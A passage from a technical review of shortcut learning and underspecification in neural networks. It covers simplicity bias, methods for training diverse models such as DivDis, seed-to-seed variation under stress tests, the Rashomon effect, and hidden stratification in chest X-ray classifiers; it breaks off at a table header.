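The collages extend an earlier design with two tiles. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 vehicle and trained four well-known convolutional networks on 50,000 such images. All four reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the vehicles at random did not change the networks' answers and barely changed the scores behind them. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it had no other information to use.

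Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature. They tested for the bias on lists of 50 numbers, in which every number perfectly predicted the label. The first number was a linear feature, between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one linear piece separates the classes. The other 49 were "5-slab" features, in which the two classes alternate in five bands along the line, so separating them takes four pieces.

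The trained networks used only the linear feature. When Shah and colleagues shuffled it across examples, the networks did no better than chance. When they shuffled all 49 complex features and left the linear one intact, the networks still separated the classes perfectly. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the complex features.

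In another experiment, the researchers added noise to the simple linear feature so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, and paired it with more complex 7-slab features that were each right 100% of the time. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on held-out data, and their accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the linear feature. The researchers also searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, selecting for held-out accuracy, but did not find a network that used the 7-slab features. Training missed a more accurate rule, as it did in Puli and colleagues' linear model.

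Puli and colleagues attributed that failure to gradient descent's tendency towards small weights. Shah and colleagues' results suggest there is also another cause. They prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, the weight on a linear feature grows within a few steps while the weight on a 3-slab feature hardly changes from its random starting value. This happens even when the linear feature separates the classes by a much narrower gap, so that a network using it alone has a smaller margin.

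Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence for such extreme behaviour came from partly artificial datasets, because researchers had no general definition of a feature. The tile borders in a collage mark where one feature ends and the next begins, but a photograph of a duck has no such borders, and no one knows how many linear pieces are needed to recognise the bill.

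### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is one reason a network might prefer a feature that is no more accurate than the alternatives. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates accuracy from all such reasons with two terms. A feature's predictivity is how often it alone gives the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

The researchers varied the two independently. They gave each example two hidden values, a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s, and mixed them into a list of 100 numbers:

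x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

Here w_c and w_s are fixed random directions, and α_c and α_s control how strongly each value shows up in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available, but the sign of z_s matches the label as often as before. In most experiments, the sign of the core value matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matched it less often.

Even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so the researchers measured how much more a network used it. With the distributions they chose, the best classifier gives the core value about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut when the shortcut is right 85% of the time. When the two values were equally predictive, the trained networks preferred the more available one, and when the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. This bias was larger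 in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

That result for linear models seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model relied on an amplified shortcut. The results probably differ because their model could use its noise columns to memorise the exceptions. In the newer experiment, the input contains only the two hidden values and the classes overlap, so a linear model has a single best solution, and multiplying a feature by 10 only divides its weight by 10.

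The same pattern appeared in images. The researchers drew a large circle and a smaller square at random positions, and each shape's colour encoded one of the two values. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's. This may partly explain why backgrounds, which usually fill most of a photograph, are such common shortcuts.

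Size can't explain why the network picks the digit, because all the tiles are equally large. The digit's advantage could come from its simple shape or from the strong contrast of its white strokes on black. In their 2022 version, Teney and colleagues shrank the images in a way that reduced contrast, mostly in the house numbers and vehicles, and then applied a correction to even out local contrast. The network still picked the digit. Contrast is probably not the whole explanation, although the correction may not have removed every difference.

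### Which feature comes first, and when a network leaves it

Theoretical work from 2026 gives a reason why available features come first. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. In a very wide network this function stays nearly constant, and with a squared-error loss the training error splits into separate components, each of which shrinks at its own rate:

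remaining error in component i after time t = starting error × exp(−η λᵢ t)

η is the learning rate and λᵢ, the eigenvalue, is large for patterns that many training examples share. If one component has an eigenvalue ten times as large as another, it will have lost 65% of its error by the time the other has lost 10%. In a dataset where most examples follow the shortcut, the shortcut has the larger eigenvalue.

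According to Lim and colleagues, the preference also outlasts training. They work this out for a linear network and data that fall into clusters. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, and every cluster has the same variance σ², the final weight on the direction of a cluster that holds a share π of the examples is

weight = π / (σ² + π)

With σ² = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.09. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The preference for the large cluster therefore depends on how much the examples within a cluster vary. This preference can also persist under a loss that controls the margin, which was Puli and colleagues' remedy.

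*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* describes a network that does eventually stop relying mainly on the shortcut. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the digit's colour as the shortcut and its shape as the core feature. The network learned colour quickly, and shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images kept the network more dependent on colour, while training on smaller batches made it less dependent. The paper's theory predicts that gradient descent on the whole dataset at once will favour the shortcut and that small random batches will favour the core feature. The theory assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature, which is a strong assumption for an ordinary network.

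The two accounts imply different outcomes at the end of training. The Waterbirds results fall between them, since longer training raised worst-group accuracy but left it well short of what other methods achieved. Both accounts also concern datasets in which some examples contradict the shortcut, and the collages have no such examples. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly by its digit, using another tile would barely reduce the loss, so nothing in training pushes it to stop relying on the digit.

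### Counting the rules that fit

If ordinary training always finds the same rule, repeating it won't reveal the others. Teney and colleagues therefore train several models together and force them to differ. They start from a formal measure:

degree of underspecification = vol(H′) / vol(H)

H is the set of all models that an architecture can express, and "vol" is the volume of a set. H′ is the largest subset of H in which every model has a low loss on both the training data and held-out data from the same source, and any two models give different answers on nearly all out-of-distribution inputs.

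The last condition is too strict for a task with two labels. Two models that both disagree with a third must agree with each other, so three models can't all disagree on nearly every input. The four collage rules don't meet it either, because any two rules agree half the time when the tiles are random. The training method uses the weaker condition that the models' answers should be statistically independent. The researchers don't compute the volumes, but suggest counting how many models can satisfy the constraints and still fit the data. They leave testing that measure to future work.

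### Making the gradients orthogonal

A model's input gradient records how much its output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A model that uses only the digit has a gradient of zero everywhere outside that tile. For two models with gradients v and w, the penalty is

independence penalty = cos²(v, w) = (v·w)² / ((v·v)(w·w))

If each tile were a single pixel, a digit model would have the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0) and a house-number model would have (0, 1, 0, 0). The penalty for this pair would be 0. It would be 1 for two digit models, and ½ for a digit model paired with a model that uses the digit and the house number equally, whose gradient would be (1, 1, 0, 0). Training minimises the usual loss for every model plus this penalty for every pair of models at every training image.

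The collages are 16 pixels wide and 16 high, so each tile has 64 pixels. Two models can each use a different pixel of the same digit, and the penalty will be 0 even though both follow that digit. This happened in the experiment, and with the penalty alone, the researchers had to train far more than 32 models before any of them used another tile.

They therefore added a constraint that keeps the gradients close to natural variations. In real pictures neighbouring pixels change together, as when a stroke gets thicker, and a change in one isolated pixel is rare. Although a collage has 256 pixels, the researchers estimated that the images vary in only about 24 independent ways. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to represent these variations, and used it to project each gradient onto the nearest natural one:

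on-manifold penalty = ‖projected gradient − gradient‖²

A gradient concentrated on one pixel changes a lot under this projection, so its penalty is high.

Two optional steps follow. In the first, the researchers drop both penalties and continue to train each model on images that are mostly scrambled, with only the pixels that model is more sensitive to than any other model is left intact. In the second, they combine the best models' pixels and train a new model on them.

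| Best model on each test (2022 version) | Models trained | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence penalty only | 1,024 | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| The 2021 method | 128 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Both penalties | 8 | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Both penalties, then further training | 8 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
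| The same, with models merged | 8 | 99.9% | 92.3% | 80.8% | 68.5% |
| Trained on test-like data | – | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

The 2021 method penalised the plain dot product of the gradients and had no constraint to natural variations. Eight models were enough to recover nearly everything the architecture can learn from each tile. The unlabelled images helped. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the training and test collages together, so its data included tiles in every combination, even those that never occur in the training collages. The autoencoder received no labels, but the mismatched collages showed that the tiles can vary separately.

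The gains on less artificial data were uneven. In Camelyon17, the task is to recognise tumours in microscope images of tissue from hospitals that did not supply training data. Using features from an already trained network, the method raised the accuracy of the best of 12 classifiers from 68.4% to 82.5%. When the researchers repeated this with ten such networks, the gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points. On GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, three models trained with both penalties often gave the same answers while depending on different parts of the picture. For yes-or-no questions with uncommon answers, the best model's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.5%. On the full range of questions, ordinary training got 35.6% on the uncommon answers, and the new method got at most 35.2%.

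### DivDis: disagreement on unlabelled images

Gradients are an indirect way of comparing rules. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, compare the answers themselves. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training data. The heads also receive unlabelled images from the setting where the model will work, and there the method pushes their answers towards independence by minimising

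mutual information = sum over answers a, b of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is how often one head answers a while the other answers b. Suppose that one head follows the digit, another follows the vehicle, and the unlabelled collages combine tiles at random. The four pairs of answers are then equally common, and the mutual information is 0. If both heads follow the digit, it is log 2, or 0.69. It is also 0.69 if one head always gives the opposite of the digit rule, since such a head would still be using only the digit. This is why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement. A further term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected one, so that no head can satisfy the objective by giving every image the same label.

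The second stage chooses a head. The program finds the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that classifies those images most accurately. In the paper's example, a network is trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds, and labelling a single image of a cow in a desert is enough to show which head learned the animals.

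By default, DivDis uses two heads and 16 labels. Lee and colleagues report that it improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by over 15% when tuned without background labels. In experiments where the spurious feature matched the label in every training example, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels.

DivDis learns two models by default, but its objective works for any number of heads, and Lee and colleagues trained 20 on a simple two-dimensional problem. Teney and colleagues object that it learns only two models and so could not do well on collages with four informative tiles. The comparison on the collages doesn't include DivDis, so how well it would do there is unknown. Both methods need unlabelled images in which the features don't always occur together. If every unlabelled cow also stood on grass, a head that relied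 on the animal and a head that relied on the background would make identical predictions, and the DivDis objective would not favour that pair.

### Someone still has to choose

Every figure in the last table is the score of the best model on that test, so getting these scores requires already knowing which model to use. Teney and colleagues call their method a partial solution for this reason. They made the same point in 2021 with a dataset of photographs of people doing things in typical places, such as climbing on rock. The same photographs and labels could equally be used for recognising the places. The penalties can't determine which model to use, because they treat all the features alike and the right choice varies from task to task. Teney and colleagues note that shape should usually count for more than colour in recognising objects, but that the opposite can make sense for traffic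 signs.

Asking which rule networks learn most reliably doesn't help either, because they also reliably learn rules that nobody asked for. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 images fixed and searched for ways to divide them into two classes so that separately trained networks would agree on how to classify new images. They found many, including one that seems to follow the background.

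If four models each follow one tile perfectly, a person can choose among them by labeling two collages. In the first, the digit and the house number indicate one label while the clothing and the vehicle indicate the other, so the person's answer eliminates two models. The second collage separates the remaining two. Real models are harder to tell apart. The best vehicle model in the eight-model run was right only 62.1% of the time before further training, and a model that guesses will quite often label 55 out of 100 collages correctly. It is also possible that none of the models learned the intended rule. Teney and colleagues warn that with too few models, one may mix intended and spurious features, and that with too many, several may each learn a fragment of the intended rule.

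On Camelyon17, the model that did best on one set of unfamiliar hospitals was typically not the one that did best on another. Labeled images from the hospitals where the model would be used solved most of this problem. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on them correlated 99.87% with their accuracy on the test set.

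## Identical training runs that differ outside the test set

All 32 networks trained on the collages learned to use the digit, whatever random values they started from. On many other tasks, the learned rule varies between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues showed this in 2020 by training the same models repeatedly and comparing the copies.

Their protocol keeps the data, architecture and training procedure fixed and changes only something arbitrary and unrelated to the task, usually the random seed. This number starts the computer's random-number generator, and so determines the network's initial parameters and the order in which it receives the training examples. The researchers check that all the trained copies score nearly the same on the ordinary held-out test, then compare them on stress tests, which are evaluations built to reveal which rule a model learned.

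The copies that tie on the held-out test are a sample from a larger set, which the researchers call F*. If R(f) is the expected loss of a predictor f on new data from the training source, and ε is the largest difference that counts as a tie, then

F* = all predictors f that the pipeline could return with R(f) ≤ lowest achievable R + ε

Underspecification becomes a problem when the predictors in this set behave differently on other data. Retraining finds only some of these predictors, as the collages showed.

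D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides the ordinary test set by some feature, such as a patient's skin type, and scores each part separately. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is one such score. A shifted test measures average performance on data from a different distribution, such as blurred photographs or images from another camera.

A contrastive test compares a model's answers to an input and to altered versions of the same input. One of the models in the study predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers shifted the times in each patient's record by a fixed number of hours, assuming that risk should depend on the patient's body and not on when the hospital runs its tests. The shift changed many decisions in each of two copies of the model that differed only in their random seed, but mostly for different patients or at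 different times.

### An epidemic with several possible endings

A simulated epidemic shows how several settings of a model can fit the same data and then diverge. The model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − I / D

dR/dt = I / D

β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is how many days they stay infectious. The simulated data come from exactly this model, so the only task is to recover β and D from the early infection counts.

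Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so S / N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The data determine this difference but not the two numbers in it. Here are three settings that all give a growth rate of 0.10 per day, so that infections double about once a week:

| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth, β − 1/D | Most people infected at once, out of 1 million |
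| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.10 | 1 | 0.10 | about 4,300 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 0.10 | about 63,000 |
| 0.15 | 20 | 0.10 | about 300,000 |

The last column follows from the equations. Infections peak when S has fallen to N/(βD), and the share of people infected at that point is 1 − (1 + log βD)/(βD). As with the bird photographs, a held-out test on randomly chosen early days couldn't distinguish the three settings.

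When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other information, such as how long patients shed the virus and how often people meet.

### Photographs of objects

For object recognition, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 times from the same starting point. They stress-tested the models on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation to the ordinary test photographs, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between runs in percentage points. The ImageNet-C results are for the strongest level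 of corruption.

| Test | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy across runs is more than 20 times as large under pixelation as on the ordinary test. Sampling noise can't explain the spread under pixelation, because if each run's mistakes were random and independent, accuracy on 50,000 images would vary by less than 0.2 points.

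The effect is smaller on ObjectNet. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation was twice as large as on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes, and for BiT it was five times as large. Randomly scattered mistakes would be very unlikely to produce the differences between runs on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT), but could plausibly produce those on the ordinary test (p = 0.203 and 0.474).

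The ordinary score also predicted the corruption scores poorly. None of the correlations between them was distinguishable from zero, although with 50 runs a correlation of about 0.2 could easily go undetected. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT, so BiT runs that scored higher on ImageNet tended to score higher on ObjectNet too.

### Retinas and skin

The medical studies used the same protocol on models designed for clinics, with ten runs each. The evidence from them is weaker.

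D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. The runs differed only in their random values at the start of fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. AUC varied more between runs on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and a statistical test that allowed for the new camera's smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) gave p = 0.007. The paper graphs the spreads, scaled by the spread on the ordinary test, but doesn't list the values. Two of the runs also had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

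The other model names skin conditions from photographs. Here the stress test was stratified by the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it responds to sunlight. The graphs show a wider spread between runs within some skin types than on the whole test set, especially types II and IV. But smaller groups give noisier scores, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation groups of the same sizes would show by chance:

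| Skin type | Test images | Chance of a spread at least this large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and the chance of at least one result this extreme in four independent comparisons is about 11%. The researchers call these results exploratory, which seems right. The retinal study is better evidence that the seed affects how a medical model behaves on unfamiliar images.

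### What the spread shows that a drop does not

Suppose accuracy under pixelation had fallen to 19.7% across all 50 ResNet-50 runs, with a spread of only 0.1 points. Pixelation might have destroyed the detail needed to recognize the objects, or the runs might all have learned the same fragile rule because of a structural conflict or a strong inductive bias.

A difference between runs is harder to explain in these ways, because the seed contains no information about objects. If changing the seed makes a network better or worse at recognizing pixelated objects, the photographs, labels, loss and architecture didn't determine how the network would handle such images. D'Amour and colleagues also give a theoretical example, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. For any draw of these weights, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples that network's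 error but has almost no effect on a network with a different draw and the same held-out error.

Changing the seed accounts for only a few points of the drop under pixelation. The average ResNet-50 run lost 56 points and most runs lost between 51 and 61, so something that all the runs share accounts for the rest. The researchers reply that changing the seed is a very mild intervention, and conjecture that varying other arbitrary choices, such as the optimiser or the batch size, would uncover a much larger set of tied predictors. If they are right, the spread they measured is a lower limit on the effect of underspecification, but we still don't know how much of the shared drop is also due to underspecification.

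### The Rashomon effect

The idea that many models can fit the same data equally well is older than deep learning. The statistician Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes the effect as differing, equally plausible accounts with no evidence to favor any one of them.

Researchers have since defined the idea formally. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the Rashomon set contains every model in a given class whose loss on held-out data is within ε of the best model's. This set is nearly the same as F*, but researchers use it differently. Those who work on predictive multiplicity study how often its members disagree about individual cases from the training source. Teney and colleagues point out that underspecification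 also concerns how models behave on other data, which the Rashomon effect leaves out.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun define two measures of predictive multiplicity. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least two of the tied models disagree. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change when one tied model is swapped for another. If three models each misclassify 10 of 100 birds, and no bird is misclassified twice, the ambiguity is 30% and the discrepancy is 20%. All three models have the same accuracy, but the answer for 30 of the birds depends on which model the designer happened to keep. If these were loan applications instead of birds, this would matter a good deal even if the data never changed.

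Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 models in which they varied only the starting weights, only the order of the data, or only dropout. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer tied models but more disagreement among them, even though smaller sets would normally show less ambiguity, since adding a model can never lower it. The number of tied models is therefore a poor estimate of how much they differ.

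The effect also occurs in linear models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from DNA. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one variant from a cluster, and each of the 1,000 models used a different selection. They did about equally well on British participants, but their scores varied far more on participants outside that group. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

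### How much of the difference between runs is real

A test set is finite, so some runs will score higher than others by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, worked out how much of the variation is due to this luck. He trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 94.42%, and split the test set into halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half.

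If a run's mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of its test accuracy comes entirely from the individual images. Subtracting that part leaves an estimate of the real differences between runs (apart from a small correction factor):

real variance ≈ observed variance − (1/n²) × sum over images i of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

n is the number of test images and eᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and independent mistakes predict 0.145, so the real one is only about 0.03. Most of the apparent differences between runs on the ordinary test were noise.

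Jordan applied the same estimate to 1,000 ImageNet runs. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on data like the training set, but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which shows the same classes as drawings. This supports the 2020 result with far more runs and a better treatment of noise, but it also suggests that the spread can be modest. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, some pair in a group of about 50 runs would differ by more than one point.

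In other tasks the runs split into groups, so their average score describes hardly any of them. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies models that classify sequences of brackets. A model can learn to check either that the opening and closing brackets are equal in number or that they are properly nested. The stress test uses sequences such as ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule, so a model that has learned nesting scores 100% and one that has learned counting scores 0%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) likewise reports that runs of the same model tend either to succeed or to fail at adding numbers of unfamiliar length.

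### Whether pretraining narrows the spread

Most models are now pretrained, meaning they start from a network that has already learned from a very large dataset. Results for BiT, a pretrained model, are mixed on whether this makes training runs behave more alike. The spread between BiT runs was a third of ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but more than twice ResNet-50's on images with changed contrast.

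Models that start from identical pretrained weights can still generalize differently. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP models, pretrained on images and their captions, to judge whether two shapes are the same. Only the order of the training examples varied between runs. In the two setups that generalized best, most of the five runs did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all of them.

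The pretraining seed also matters. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender, they compared ratings for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the ratings when "a man" replaced "a woman". The correlation between this difference in ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the runs, and had little relation to the models' accuracy. On another task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same pretraining run tended to rely on gender to a similar degree.

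*PolyPythias* (2025) is more reassuring. It compares fifty pretraining runs of language models in several sizes and finds that accuracy on standard benchmarks is mostly consistent between seeds. Only two runs stood out, and both had sudden jumps in their training loss, so an ordinary check would have caught them. But these benchmarks measure general ability and aren't designed to distinguish between rules that fit the training data equally well.

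Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did use such a test. They pretrained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) 278 times on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so each model had to infer the map. They then fine-tuned the models to find the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The stress test mixed cities from the two regions.

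The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, and the median model got 89% of ordinary held-out questions right. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed. Models with lower losses tended to generalize better, but only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest losses were among the 15 that generalized best.

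The models seem to generalize differently because they represent the text differently internally. When the researchers trained two weak models to copy a strong model's internal representation of the text, their accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the strong model's outputs on the same text left them at about 7%. A model's outputs on familiar data therefore did not carry the information that determined how well it would generalize.

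These are tiny models in an artificial world, but the researchers repeated the copying experiment with two real language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Copying again improved generalization, though only when they copied the deeper layers. On present evidence, pretraining makes ordinary benchmark scores consistent but doesn't reliably make models behave alike on unfamiliar data.

### Averaging the models, or choosing one

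One remedy for differences between runs is to average the predictions of several models. This works well when the models make independent mistakes, because the other predictions outweigh the wrong one. It works less well when the models follow different rules. Suppose that, of ten bird classifiers, three use the bird and seven use the background, and each assigns probability 0.99 to the class it predicts. For a duck on a lawn, their average probability for "waterbird" is (3 × 0.99 + 7 × 0.01)/10 = 0.30, so the average is wrong even though three of the models are right.

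D'Amour and colleagues tried averaging their 50 ResNet-50 runs, which raised accuracy on both the ordinary test and the stress tests. But on tests where the runs differed more, it took more of them to beat the best single run, and under pixelation even the average of all 50 did not beat it.

Averaging scores across seeds makes comparisons between training methods more reliable. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another. But a hospital that installs a single model still gets whatever that run learned, regardless of the average across seeds.

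The alternative is to choose the run that does best on a stress test. For pixelation, this would gain little. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 50 runs should score about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or around 25%, which is still some 50 points below the score on clean photographs. The chosen run may also do no better on other tests, because scores on different corruptions were only weakly correlated across the ImageNet runs, as were most of the stress-test scores for the BERT models.

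Even on a second test of the same kind, a different run may score best. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often a program can prove that no small change to an input will alter a model's answer. For models trained on MNIST digits, the correlation between scores on one test set and scores on another was at least 0.966, but for models trained on another dataset, Mars Frost, it was as low as 0.311.

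Choosing a model by stress test can still work if the test matches the conditions of use. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest stress test needed to decide between two given candidates. As with the collage models, someone has to know which behavior is wanted.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest building such requirements into training. In a preliminary experiment with the kidney model, they removed the time stamps from the records and retrained it. It scored as well as before on the ordinary test. Whether the model should ignore the time of day is a medical question, since kidney function does vary somewhat over the day.

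## Medical images: one label covering several conditions

A pneumothorax is a lung that has collapsed because air has leaked into the space between it and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The label "pneumothorax" covers both untreated cases, which can be fatal, and treated ones, which are usually benign. A program meant to warn doctors about a pneumothorax they haven't noticed has to work on untreated patients.

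Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A label covers several subclasses that differ in appearance and clinical importance, but the dataset doesn't record which subclass each case belongs to. A model can then fail on one subclass without anyone noticing.

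### Chest drains

The researchers examined a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then checked the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The network's AUC (the chance that it scores a random case above a random non-case) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

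If both subclasses are compared with the same X-rays of other patients, the overall AUC is the average of the two subclass AUCs, weighted by the number of cases in each. A network that was perfect on drained cases and no better than chance on the others would therefore still score 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.90. (The published figures don't quite fit this formula, which gives 0.91 and not 0.87, so the comparison sets or the shares may have differed.)

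The two groups of patients may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. But a hypothetical example shows why training would favour such a rule. Suppose there are 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them with a pneumothorax. One rule is to report a pneumothorax whenever a drain is detected. Another is to look for the collapsed lung itself, which is harder to see.

| Invented numbers | Drain rule | Lung rule |
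| --- | --- | --- |
| Treated cases found | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Untreated cases found | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| False alarms | 10 of 900 | 15 of 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The drain rule is more accurate, even though it misses every patient who needs help. This is a structural conflict, like the one between bird and background in Waterbirds.

Splitting the "pneumothorax" label into "treated" and "untreated" would not be enough to stop a model from relying on drains. A program that labeled every image with a drain "treated" and every other image "no pneumothorax" would still be right 97% of the time. But the finer labels would show that it misses every untreated case. They would also allow worst-group training, which would select the lung rule because that rule finds 75% of the untreated cases.

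The label is mainly at fault because it combines two groups that a doctor would keep apart. Doctors added the misleading cue when they inserted the drains, and the sampling made that cue more useful to the model by including four treated cases for every untreated one.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The label was positive for pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

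A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 score was itself misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled test also compares pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai with healthy patients from the NIH, and a network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

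About 91% of the pneumonia images and about 20% of the others come from Mount Sinai. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image will be right whenever the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, which happens in 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of random pairs. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the program will be right half the time by chance. Its AUC is therefore 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

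Networks can easily learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept the overall rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two sources.

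| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
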